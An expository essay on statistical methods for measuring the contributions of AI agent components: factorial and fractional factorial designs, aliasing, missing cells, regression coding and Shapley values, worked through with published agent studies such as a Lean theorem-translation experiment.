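An agent's early steps affect all its later ones. Suppose researchers compare two runs in which an agent improves a program over many rounds, one with a debugger and one without. The first round produces slightly different programs, so the agent receives different feedback and makes different changes in the second. After twenty rounds, the two runs may have little in common. The gap between their final scores then reflects both the value of the debugger and chance variation between the runs.

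In experiments with medical agents, Wang and colleagues switched on a check that reminds the agent to submit an answer if the answer file is missing, and GPT-OSS's score in the Hermes scaffold fell from 0.65 to 0.52. The whole drop came from runs that had already diverged before any reminder, and the reminders themselves changed no run's score. Using the same random seed did not prevent the divergence, because the software serving the model did not reproduce runs exactly. Running the unchanged setup twice would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

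Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, limit drift by freezing the run. They study agents that repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics processors, guided by a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler that measures speed. Their tool, CUDAnalyst, works in these steps:

1. An agent completes one full run, and the researchers save the programs from each round, or generation.
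2. They take the saved programs from one generation and give them to a model, with chosen kinds of feedback included or withheld.
3. The model plans and writes an improved version, with up to five attempts, and the researchers check whether it compiles, works correctly and runs faster than a baseline.
4. They discard the new version and return to the saved programs for the next test, so no change carries over into later generations.

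The researchers tested all eight combinations of the three feedback tools, starting every comparison from identical programs. They found that the debugger contributed very little on average but mattered in combination with the other tools.

Freezing does not remove the disagreement between leave-one-out and add-one-in. In another test, Chong and colleagues varied whether the agent had feedback and whether it made an explicit plan before writing code. The simple effects given here follow from the average contributions and interactions they report. For the model DeepSeek-V3.2 at generation 2, adding only planning lowered the success rate by about 18 points, and adding only feedback by about 20. When both were present, removing planning lowered it by 15 points and removing feedback by 13. Both components therefore look harmful under add-one-in but useful under leave-one-out, while the success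 rate was about 5 points lower with both than with neither. Estimates for single early generations are noisy, but the reversal shows how much the methods can disagree when the interaction is large, here 33 points.

Freezing measures only a component's immediate effect. If an early search leads an agent to a better approach, the benefit in later rounds is also due to search, but a frozen test leaves it out. Freezing is useful for finding out when in a run a component helps. A release decision depends on the total effect, and measuring that requires complete runs with and without the component, repeated often enough to average out random variation between runs.

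## Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design scores all 2ᵏ combinations of k components. Agricultural researchers developed the method in the early twentieth century to test several treatments in one field experiment. In human trials, researchers randomly assign participants to the combinations, but with agents they usually run the same tasks under every combination. They can calculate every leave-one-out and add-one-in effect from the scores, which also cover the combinations those two procedures skip.

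### Formulas for main effects and interactions

The main effect of a component i is the average of its simple effects:

main effect of i = (1/2ᵏ⁻¹) × Σ [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)].

The sum runs over the 2ᵏ⁻¹ sets A that leave i out. The interaction between i and j is the difference of differences, averaged over the 2ᵏ⁻² sets A that leave out both:

interaction of i and j = (1/2ᵏ⁻²) × Σ [v(A ∪ {i, j}) − v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A ∪ {j}) + v(A)].

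A three-way interaction is the change in a two-way interaction when a third component comes on, and higher-order interactions continue the pattern.

Textbooks often report a two-way interaction as half the difference of differences. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define every effect as the mean of one half of the cells minus the mean of the other half. For the interaction of model and search, the first half contains the cells where both are on or both are off, and the second half contains those where only one is on. With the earlier scores of 10%, 30%, 40% and 50%, this gives (10 + 50)/2 − (30 + 40)/2 = −5, whereas the difference of differences is −10.

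Halving the interaction gives it the same standard error as a main effect, but readers can mistake the halved value for the full one. In that table, the model's simple effects are 30 and 20 points, so its main effect is 25, the full interaction is −10 and the halved interaction is −5. A reader who took −5 for the full interaction would calculate simple effects of 27.5 and 22.5.

Factorial designs estimate main effects efficiently because every run contributes to all of the estimates. Suppose researchers have 400 runs to study four components. Leave-one-out splits the runs into five configurations of 80, so each effect is estimated by comparing 80 runs with another 80. A full factorial has 16 cells of 25 runs, but each main effect is estimated by comparing the 200 runs that had the component with the 200 that did not. If the runs are equally noisy and independent, the standard error is about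 37% smaller than with leave-one-out.

Simple effects become less precise. The estimated drop from removing the model from the full setup now depends on two cells of 25 runs each, and its standard error is about 79% larger than under leave-one-out. Two-way interactions have twice the standard error of a main effect, so measuring one equally well takes four times as many runs. A company that needs only v({M, S, C, O}) − v({S, C, O}) should run only those two cells.

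### Getting the same numbers from a regression

Most researchers calculate factorial effects with a regression. For two components it is

score = b₀ + b₁M + b₂S + b₃(M × S),

where M and S are numbers that record whether the model and search were on. The meaning of the coefficients depends on which numbers stand for on and off, as Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, prove. For the same table of four scores, three common codings give these results.

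| On and off coded as | Model (b₁) | Search (b₂) | Model × search (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 0** | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| **+1 and −1** | 12.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| **+½ and −½** | 25 | 15 | −10 |

If the settings are coded as 1 and 0, the coefficient on "model" is the model's simple effect for people without search. Papers sometimes call this the main effect, but here it is 5 points higher than the average effect. If the settings are coded as +1 and −1, doubling the coefficients gives the main effects and half the interaction. With +½ and −½, the coefficients equal the main effects and the full interaction.

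Zhao and Ding generalise the last row. Subtracting a number between 0 and 1 from each 1-or-0 variable changes the weights in the average, so researchers can match the weights to the population they are studying. If nine people in ten have search, subtracting 0.9 from S makes the coefficient on the model 21, the weighted average calculated earlier for that population.

None of this requires the data to follow a straight-line model. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) shows that regression leads to the same inferences for these designs as an analysis based only on the random assignment. The standard errors need care when cells differ in size, because pass rates near 50% vary more from sample to sample than pass rates near 10%, and ordinary regression ignores the difference. HC2 standard errors, which allow each cell its own variance, are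 correct according to *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2019). If agents attempt the same tasks in every cell, the analysis also has to treat each task's scores as related.

### Eight cells and 400 theorems

The Lean study by Zhang and colleagues is a full factorial design small enough to follow cell by cell. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The agents had to translate 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, but did not have to prove them. There were 100 theorems each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra.

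GPT-5.2 was the orchestrator, the model that ran the loop and called the tools. The researchers switched three components on and off:

- Translation (T) let GPT-5.2 request a draft from Herald, a small outside model trained specially for Lean.
- Feedback (F) let it run the Lean compiler on its code and read the error messages.
- Search (S) let it look up definitions in Lean's mathematical library and search the web.

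A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and if both judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted its meaning. The table gives the percentage of faithful translations.

| | Neither F nor S | S only | F only | F and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation off** | 19.75 | 33.00 | 61.25 | 62.00 |
| **Translation on** | 24.50 | 36.00 | 58.75 | 60.50 |
| **Change from translation** | +4.75 | +3.00 | −2.50 | −1.50 |

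The four cells with feedback average 60.6% and the four without it average 28.3%, so the main effect of feedback is 32.3 points (95% interval 28.7 to 35.9). The main effect of search is 6.8 points (3.6 to 10.0) and that of translation is 0.9 (−2.1 to 4.0). Feedback helped most in complex analysis, where it added 53 points, and it added about 20 in algebra and topology.

Because the table is complete, it also shows what simpler studies of the same agent would have reported.

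| | Added to the bare setup | Main effect | Removed from the full setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | 41.50 | 32.3 | 24.50 |
| **Search** | 13.25 | 6.8 | 1.75 |
| **Translation** | 4.75 | 0.9 | −1.50 |
| **Total** | 59.50 | 40.1 | 24.75 |

The three tools together raised the score by 40.75 points. Their main effects add up to about 0.7 points less, a gap equal to a quarter of the three-way interaction of 2.75 points. Summing the gains from adding each tool alone to the bare setup overstates the total by almost half, while summing the losses from removing each tool alone from the full setup understates it by about two-fifths.

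#### Search and feedback as substitutes

Search adds an average of 12.4 points without feedback and 1.2 with it across the two translation settings. The interaction is −11.1, so the two tools are strong substitutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since both tools query the same installed copy of Lean and its library. A compiler error about an unknown name gives the agent much of the information a lookup would have provided.

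The tool logs, which are complete for 384 theorems, support that explanation. Without translation, adding search reduced the agent's compiler runs from 1,496 to 1,050, but the agent also made 1,726 searches, so its total tool calls rose considerably. Whether search made the agent more efficient therefore depends on how many fewer resources a search uses than a compiler run.

#### From help to harm

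Translation adds 3.9 points on average when feedback is off and subtracts 2.0 when it is on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that once the agent can repair its own code, a specialist's draft may anchor it to a poor starting point. If so, an outside model that helps a weak setup could make a strong one worse, and averaging the two effects to 0.9 points would hide both.

However, the evidence for this reversal is weak. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin on each two-way interaction would be about ±6.5 points. The −11.1 interaction between feedback and search is well outside that margin, but the −5.9 interaction between feedback and translation is within it. The margin may be somewhat narrower because every cell used the same theorems. In the full setup, the agent requested only 112 drafts for the 384 logged theorems, so Herald could have directly affected at most 29% of them.

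The estimated effects depend heavily on the cell for an agent without tools, which the researchers did not run. They instead used 19.75%, GPT-5.2's score when it answered once, reasoning that an agent without tools reduces to a single answer. An agent allowed to reread and revise its work might do better. If it scored 5 points higher, the main effect of translation would fall from 0.9 to −0.3, and the interaction between translation and feedback would shrink from −5.9 to −3.4.

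The scores also depend on the judges. A Lean expert reviewed 138 accepted translations and put three below the threshold. But the expert could see the judges' scores and did not review rejected translations, so this check cannot show whether the judges wrongly rejected more translations in some cells than in others.

#### The component that was always on

All eight cells use GPT-5.2, so the study doesn't measure the model's own contribution. The 32.3-point gain from compiler feedback was measured only with GPT-5.2, and a model that is worse at interpreting error messages might gain far less.

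Measuring GPT-5.2's contribution would require replacing it with another model. Zhang and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind by running two other models as orchestrators, with no tools and with all three tools.

| Orchestrator | One answer, no tools | All three tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 19.75% | 60.50% | 40.75 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 28.50% | 65.50% | 37.00 |
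| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 28.00% | 65.50% | 37.50 |

Replacing GPT-5.2 with Sonnet adds 8.75 points without tools and 5 with them, which is the full spread among the models in each case. It looks as if tools substitute slightly for model quality. But with 400 theorems per cell, the margin of error on that 3.75-point difference is roughly ±9 points if the runs are independent.

Zhang and colleagues switched on all three tools together for Sonnet and Gemini, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of compiler feedback from that of search or translation. The similar final scores therefore do not confirm their claim that compiler feedback dominates regardless of the model. Running all eight tool combinations with each orchestrator would take 24 cells and would answer the question.

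When the model is a factor, averaging results over the models is not always meaningful. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a full factorial with six factors, one of which was the coding agent (Codex or Claude Code). The agent and three other factors had two settings each, and the remaining two had three, for a total of 144 runs. The researchers also varied effort, but found it interpretable only within a single agent, so they analysed each agent separately instead of averaging over both.

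### Running half of the cells

Sixteen cells may be too many, especially in a human trial where every arm needs enough participants. A fractional factorial design uses a balanced subset of them. To build a half-fraction for four components, researchers write + for on and − for off. They list the eight combinations of the model (M), search (S) and code execution (C), then set outside models (O) in each one to the product of the other three signs.

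| Components on | M | S | C | O = M×S×C | M×S | C×O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| **M, O** | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| **S, O** | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| **M, S** | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| **C, O** | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| **M, C** | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| **S, C** | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| **All four** | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Each component is on in four cells and off in four, so researchers can estimate its main effect as before. But the last two columns are identical, so the estimated interaction between the model and search always equals the estimated interaction between code execution and outside models. The other two-way interactions pair up in the same way, M×C with S×O and M×O with S×C. Each main effect shares its column with the three-way interaction of the other components.

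Statisticians call such effects aliased, or confounded. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of the institute's statistics handbook, explains it as the price of using a product column for a new component. Pashley and Bind give the consequence in a formula. With every effect on the halved scale, where a three-way interaction is a quarter of the raw difference, the expected estimate for the model is

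main effect of M + interaction of S, C and O.

A fractional design's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, summarises which kinds of effects it mixes together. At resolution III, main effects mix with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, as in the table above, main effects mix only with three-way or higher interactions, but two-way interactions mix with each other. At resolution V, two-way interactions also mix only with three-way or higher interactions.

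Users of these designs usually assume that interactions among three or more components are small. This assumption can fail badly when tools work only together. Suppose participants succeed 60% of the time when they have the model, search and code execution, and never otherwise, whether or not they have outside models. In the half-fraction, only the cell with all four components scores above zero, so each component gets an estimated main effect of 60/4 = 15 points. That estimate is correct for the model, search and code execution. The true effect of outside models is zero, and their estimated 15 points come entirely from the three-way interaction of the other components. Running the other eight cells instead would give outside models an estimated effect of −15 points.

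Another drawback of the fraction for measuring a model's contribution is that it contains no simple effects, because any two of its cells differ in at least two components. Its cells are the empty setup, the full setup, and the six pairs that leave-one-out and add-one-in both miss. The other half contains v({S, C, O}), the score a company needs when deciding whether to withhold the model.

#### Half of the Lean table

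With three components, a half-fraction has four cells and only resolution III. The Lean data show how misleading this can be, because the full answer is known. Suppose Zhang and colleagues had run only T, F, S and TFS, which scored 24.50, 61.25, 33.00 and 60.50. The estimate for translation would have been

(24.50 + 60.50)/2 − (61.25 + 33.00)/2 = −4.6.

The other four cells (none, TF, TS and FS) would have given a different picture again.

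| | T, F, S and TFS | None, TF, TS and FS | All eight cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | 32.1 | 32.5 | 32.3 |
| **Search** | 3.9 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| **Translation** | −4.6 | +6.5 | +0.9 |

Translation changes sign because its estimate includes half of the interaction between feedback and search. In the first half-fraction, the estimate is 0.9 + ½ × (−11.1) = −4.6, and in the second, the interaction term is subtracted instead of added. Researchers could not detect this problem from either set of four scores alone. A team that ran the first half would remove the translator as harmful, while a team that ran the second would keep it as nearly as useful as search. The feedback estimate changes little because it includes half of the interaction between search and translation, which is only −0.4.

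Large effects tend to remain detectable in a fractional factorial design, but an aliased interaction between other factors can determine the estimated size and sign of a small effect. A tested model's advantage over a good free model is likely to be one of the small effects.

#### Two fractions in practice

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the eight-cell design in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* to test four additions to a coding agent that wrote input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. The additions were semantic search of the documentation, a memory sheet of common terms, a validator the agent could call, and a stop check that ran the same validation before letting the agent finish. The researchers rejected one-at-a-time ablation because it cannot separate main effects from interactions, and they judged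 running all 16 cells too expensive.

Each file's score, from 0 to 1, measured its similarity to a reference file. The experiment used 17 tasks, with three runs per cell. The bare agent already scored 0.910. Semantic search lowered the score by 0.037 on average, while the validator raised it by 0.011, memory raised it by 0.008 and the stop check lowered it by 0.008.

The validator and the stop check overlap, so an interaction between them is likely. This fraction cannot separate that interaction from the one between semantic search and memory. Their combined contrast, calculated from the published cells, is about +0.002, but two larger interactions of opposite sign could produce the same figure. Ho and colleagues warn that the overlap makes the validator's main effect less clear.

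The researchers also ran a ninth cell with everything except semantic search, which helps check whether the effects add up. The main effects predict a score of 0.923 for this cell, and it scored 0.911, a gap well within the variation between runs. On ten harder tasks, where the additions raised scores more, the researchers ran only three of the eight factorial cells. Three cells are too few to estimate a main effect for each addition, so the fractional design gives main effects only for the tasks on which the additions mattered least.

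Five components allow a better half-fraction. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the training and architecture of a small language model using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The design has resolution V, so each two-way interaction mixes only with a three-way interaction. Sengupta trained each of the 16 combinations twice, with different random seeds, and measured loss, a prediction error (lower is better).

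The largest two-way contrast was 0.012, between a new optimiser and a new type of layer. Sengupta uses the halved convention, so either change alters the other's benefit by about 0.024, provided the three-way interaction is negligible. The optimiser lowered loss by 0.051 on average, so its benefit would be about 0.063 without the new layers and 0.038 with them.

One change, an extra gate in the attention layers, lowered loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the basic model. Across the 16 selected combinations, it raised loss by an average of 0.002, which is within the margin of error. The combination with all five changes had the lowest loss in the set. Dropping the gate might lower it further, but the combination with only the other four changes was in the half that Sengupta did not train.

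Repeating the runs gave a better estimate of the noise. With one run per combination, the statistical model has as many coefficients as observations, which leaves no data for estimating random variation. A standard workaround estimates the noise from the spread of the effects, but here that estimate was about six times too large and hid benefits that the repeats revealed. The repeats did not help separate aliased effects, because each repeat contains the same 16 combinations.

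Only different cells can do that. The usual remedy for the eight-cell design, described by NIST, is to run the other half and combine the two into a full factorial. A team can therefore start with one half and run the second only if the interactions look important. In AI studies, the gap between batches carries some risk because search results and commercial models may change. A change that shifts every score equally distorts only the four-way interaction, but one that affects only cells with search is more damaging. When one main effect is in doubt, a few well-chosen extra cells may be enough.

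### Impossible and missing cells

Some combinations of settings are impossible. If participants can reach an outside model only by writing code that calls it over the internet, turning code execution off also turns outside models off. This rules out the four of the 16 cells that have outside models on and code execution off. Two of those four are in the eight-cell fraction, so using the fraction does not avoid the problem.

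Pashley and Bind point out that a fractional design depends on the scores of cells that nobody runs. A main effect averages over all settings of the other components, so all of those scores must at least be well defined. If four of the settings are impossible, the main effect of outside models is undefined, however good the data from the remaining cells are.

Researchers can avoid impossible combinations by merging code execution and outside models into one factor with three settings (neither, code only, and code with outside models). Crossing this factor with the model and search gives 12 cells. The difference between "code only" and "code with outside models" then measures what outside models add for people who can run code, who are the only people able to use them.

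Filling an impossible cell with a zero is worse than leaving it out. Zhang and colleagues could have added eight cells with no orchestrator and recorded 0% in each, since tools without a model translate nothing. The main effect of feedback would then have fallen from 32.3 to 16.2, even though the agent had not changed. The new table would also have shown a large interaction between GPT-5.2 and feedback, but only because feedback has no effect without a model to read the error messages.

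Other cells are possible but missing, because the budget ran out or a run failed. Pashley and Bind set out several ways to proceed, and the Lean table shows how much the choice matters. If the cell with translation and feedback (TF) were missing, the seven remaining cells would offer at least three estimates of the effect of translation, whose true main effect is 0.9:

- Averaging the three simple effects that remain gives (4.75 + 3.00 − 1.50)/3 = 2.1.
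- Using only the empty cell, T, FS and TFS mixes translation with the three-way interaction and gives 1.6.
- Falling back on the intact half-fraction of T, F, S and TFS gives −4.6.

The second estimate is the closest because the three-way interaction is small. If the TF combination were impossible rather than missing, it would be natural to report 2.1 as the average over the three settings that exist. When a cell is missing and the model includes all interactions, regression software drops a term, which amounts to assuming that the term is zero. The output includes no explanation of this choice.

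Gaps like these are common when agents are expensive to run. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that search documents before answering, planned 242 configurations and ran 167. Limits on access to GPT-5.1 and the need to reset a database between groups of runs prevented the rest. The completed configurations were still enough to estimate all the planned main effects and two-way interactions, with less statistical power, but one of the four settings for enriching the documents was never run.

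When the set of cells is unbalanced, the estimated effect of one component can also include the effects of others. In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues tested their four additions on LAMMPS, a program for simulating molecules, using six combinations and a score from 0 to 10. With the model DeepSeek v4-flash, they report a main effect of 2.13 for memory, the largest of the four. But memory was on in five of the six cells, always with at least one other addition. The 2.13 is the average score of those five cells, 6.69, minus the bare agent's 4.56, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from memory.

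Among the same six cells, two pairs differ only in retrieval, so they allow a fair test of it. Retrieval added 0.56 with memory and the stop check on, and 1.78 with the validator on as well. These average 1.17, while Ho and colleagues report a main effect of 1.55. They call their figures descriptive, and each cell had only one run of nine tasks, so even the differences within these pairs are rough.

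### Leaving out the interaction terms

A full factorial trial can still give a misleading answer if the analysis ignores interactions. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) distinguish a long regression, which includes all the interactions, from a short one, which includes none. They examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, of which 19 used the short regression.

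The attraction is statistical power. If there are no interactions, the short regression detects effects that the long one would miss. If there are interactions, its tests can be wrong. In the hypothetical trial with the model and search, the long regression with 1-and-0 coding estimates that the model adds 30 points for people without search. The short one estimates

30 + ½ × (−10) = 25.

This is the correct main effect if the cells are equal in size. It is a biased estimate of the model's effect compared with having nothing (30) or with ordinary internet access (20).

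With unequal cells, the short estimate may not match any useful average. Suppose each cell has 100 people except the one with both components, which has 20. The short regression gives more weight to comparisons with more data, so people without search get three-quarters of the weight and people with search get one-quarter. Its estimate of the model's effect is therefore 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5. Dividing the participants differently would change this estimate even if the effects stayed the same.

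A regression on the Lean data with only the three main effects predicts that the agent will do best with all three tools, at 64.5%. The full setup scored 60.5%, behind feedback with search at 62.0% and feedback alone at 61.25%. The regression also estimates that search adds 6.8 points regardless of which other tools are on, but search added only about 1.2 points when the agent already had feedback. A developer paying for each search in that case would get less than a fifth of the expected benefit.

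Testing the interaction first and dropping it if it is not significant does not solve the problem in small trials. If the hypothetical trial had 110 participants (the median in the survey by Paskov and colleagues) split evenly over its four cells, it would give an interaction of −10 points with a margin of about ±33. The test would usually be non-significant, and the researchers would then report one effect for everyone, although the true effects were 30 and 20 points. Keeping the interaction in the regression and reporting both simple effects gives wider intervals, but each interval applies to people with a stated set of tools.

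## Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A complete factorial table gives several effects for each component, depending on which other components are on. The Shapley value combines these effects into one figure per component, and the figures always add up to the total gain of the full setup. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide winnings among players who cooperate in a game. In an AI evaluation, the players are the components, and the winnings are the rise in score from v(∅) to v(N), where N is the full set of components.

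### Averaging over the orders

Suppose researchers build up the full setup one component at a time and record how much the score changes when component i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)].

The sum runs over all sets A that leave out i, |A| is the number of components in A, and n! is the number of ways to order n components (3! = 6). *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the formula to teams of language models, explains the fraction as the share of all orders in which exactly the members of A come before i. What i adds depends on which components come before it but not on their order, so all of these orders give the same change.

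The eight cells of the Lean study are enough to calculate the Shapley values by hand. Its three tools were compiler feedback (F), search (S) and drafts from a specialist translation model (T), and together they raised the score from 19.75% to 60.50%.

| Order of adding | Feedback | Search | Translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F, S, T** | 41.50 | 0.75 | −1.50 | 40.75 |
| **F, T, S** | 41.50 | 1.75 | −2.50 | 40.75 |
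| **S, F, T** | 29.00 | 13.25 | −1.50 | 40.75 |
| **S, T, F** | 24.50 | 13.25 | 3.00 | 40.75 |
| **T, F, S** | 34.25 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 40.75 |
| **T, S, F** | 24.50 | 11.50 | 4.75 | 40.75 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 32.5 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 40.75 |

Leave-one-out uses only the orders in which a tool comes last, and its three effects total 24.75. Add-one-in uses only the orders in which a tool comes first, and its effects total 59.5. Every row of the table adds up to the actual gain, so the Shapley values do too.

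The Shapley values are close to the main effects of 32.3, 6.8 and 0.9. Both are averages of simple effects, but with different weights. A main effect (called the Banzhaf value in game theory) gives every set A the same weight, while the Shapley value gives every size of A the same total weight. With ten components, the effect of adding one component to the empty setup has a weight of 1/10 in that component's Shapley value but only 1/512 in its main effect.

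### Four axioms

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) restates a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953, which says that only one way of dividing the gain satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total gain.
- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a component that never changes the score gets zero.
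- **Linearity:** adding two sets of scores together adds the shares together.

Leave-one-out and add-one-in break efficiency, as do main effects when there are three or more components. Removing components in one fixed sequence satisfies efficiency but breaks symmetry, because two perfect substitutes get different amounts of credit.

Because Shapley values are linear, they are easy to break down by type of task. The Lean benchmark has 100 theorems from each of four fields, so the Shapley value of feedback on the whole benchmark is the average of its values in the four fields. This averaging works for average scores but not for ratios such as "4.16 times as accurate".

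The axioms define a fair division, but a share that meets them need not match the effect of any real change. Feedback has a Shapley value of 32.5, but switching it on added 41.5, 34.25, 29 or 24.5 points, depending on the other tools. *Compositional RL* interprets the value as a model's expected usefulness across the teams it might join. That holds only if teams form with the frequencies given by the formula's weights. A company that already knows which tools its users have can look up the relevant simple effect instead.

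### Harsanyi dividends

A Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of the gain that belongs to one exact combination of components. The dividend of a single component is what it adds by itself. For a larger set A, it is what remains of the gain after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller combinations inside A:

d(A) = v(A) − v(∅) − the sum of d(B) over all smaller non-empty sets B within A.

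For a combination of two components, the dividend is the interaction between them with everything else switched off. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the components in the combination.

| Combination | Dividend | To feedback | To search | To translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F** | 41.50 | 41.50 | | |
| **S** | 13.25 | | 13.25 | |
| **T** | 4.75 | | | 4.75 |
| **F and S** | −12.50 | −6.25 | −6.25 | |
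| **F and T** | −7.25 | −3.63 | | −3.63 |
| **S and T** | −1.75 | | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| **F, S and T** | 2.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Total** | 40.75 | 32.5 | 7.0 | 1.2 |

Feedback and search overlap by 12.5 points, and half of that is subtracted from each tool's share. The experiment measures the overlap but can't show which tool is redundant, so the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom. Publishing the dividends alongside the shares lets readers see how much of each share depends on that axiom.

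*Beyond Compilation* (2026), a later version of the Lean study, repeated the eight cells on 227 statements. Its scores give a similar pattern, with Shapley values of 27.6 for feedback, 8.9 for search and 1.4 for translation. It also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. The judge accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-5.2 without tools. The three tools together could therefore add at most 16.7 points to either newer model, less than half of what they added to GPT-5.2. The newer models may have seen the textbooks in training, but either way, a tool's Shapley value applies only to the model used to measure it.

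### All 32 versions of a scaffold

Liu scored every combination of five scaffold parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 100 questions per cell. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the correct answer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Liu also ran all 32 combinations on HotpotQA with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The Shapley values in the last column are calculated from those published scores.

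| | HotpotQA, 8B | GSM8K, 8B | HotpotQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool use** | +0.177 | +0.194 | +0.302 |
| **Structured reasoning** | +0.028 | +0.023 | +0.003 |
| **Reflection** | +0.004 | +0.065 | −0.001 |
| **Memory** | −0.016 | +0.015 | −0.010 |
| **Planning** | −0.029 | −0.057 | −0.023 |

Liu reports that tool use accounts for 70% of the scaffold's value on HotpotQA, but that percentage counts negative shares as positive. The full scaffold raised the 8B model's score by only 0.163, which is less than tool use's share because planning and memory cancel part of it. Percentages of a total are hard to interpret when some shares are negative.

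Planning's Shapley value has a 95% interval of −0.055 to −0.003, so planning probably lowered the score on average. Adding it to tools alone lowered the score by 0.080, but removing it from the full scaffold raised the score by just 0.003. A developer who already runs all five parts would therefore gain almost nothing by dropping planning, despite its negative Shapley value.

#### The best subset and the full set

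On HotpotQA with the 8B model, tools alone scored highest, at 0.284, while all five parts together scored 0.210. The best of 31 noisy scores will often beat the full set by luck, so Liu repeated important cells with ten random seeds. Tools alone averaged 0.233 and the full set 0.177 (p = 0.023), and the difference remained significant without the original seed (p = 0.046).

The evidence in other settings is weaker. On GSM8K, tools with structured reasoning and reflection solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for the full set, but this result comes from one seed. The 70B model scored 0.441 with its best subset and 0.372 with the full set, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on eight combinations, scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with the full set.

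Liu also warns against building a scaffold greedily, by adding whichever part helps most until no part helps. Liu says this procedure would stop at tools alone on GSM8K, with a score of 22%. The published scores contradict this, because adding reflection to tools raised the score to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result.

#### Two regressions

A regression with only the five main effects explained 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA cells. Adding all ten two-way interactions raised this to 94%, but it lowered R² from 0.87 to 0.75 when Liu predicted each cell from the other 31. Liu concludes that the effects are mostly additive and that developers can judge each part independently.

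That conclusion is too strong. Tool use alone explains 86% of the variation, so the good fit mostly reflects that one effect. Among scaffolds that have tools, the interactions can still determine which is best. Structured reasoning lowered the score by about 0.07 when added to tools alone and raised it by 0.09 when planning and reflection were also on. The larger regression estimates 16 coefficients from 32 noisy scores, so it may predict poorly only because there are too few data to estimate the interactions.

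#### A fragile three-way term

The largest interaction Liu found was among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, with a dividend of about +0.175. Structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score when added to tools alone, but adding both lowered it much less than their separate effects combined. Liu calls the finding exploratory because its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352.

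There are further reasons to doubt the three-way dividend, which is the interaction of structured reasoning and reflection with tools on, minus the same interaction with tools off. With tools on, the interaction was +0.126 for the original seed but only +0.045 in the ten-seed averages. The three-way dividend was close to zero on GSM8K and about −0.05 for the 70B model. It adds and subtracts eight cells at full weight, so their errors accumulate. Shapley values are less sensitive to these errors. An error of 0.05 in the tools-only cell changes the dividend by 0.05 but the Shapley value of tool use by 0.01.

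#### From 8B to 70B

Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. Averaged over ten seeds, the 8B model's drop was smaller, at 0.040, and the 70B result comes from one seed. If the reversal is real, the larger model may have benefited from self-criticism that distracted the smaller one. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, especially since Liu compressed the 70B model's weights to 4 bits.

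The models are small by 2026 standards, and each answer took at most four steps of 256 tokens. Planning and memory have little chance to help in such short runs, so their low shares may not carry over to agents that work for hours. The submission instructions that came with the tools also inflate the share of tool use.

### Upgrading one role at a time

An agent cannot work without a model, so *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats model upgrades as the players. Its method, ShapleyFlow, uses an agent with four roles. Planning breaks the task into parts, reasoning works out the next step, action turns that step into a correctly formatted command, and reflection analyses failures. Llama3-8B fills every role by default, and each player is an upgrade from Llama3-8B to the tested model in one role, which gives 16 combinations.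 The team first published the method as CapaBench in *Who's the MVP?* (2025), but CapaBench now refers to their benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks in seven domains.

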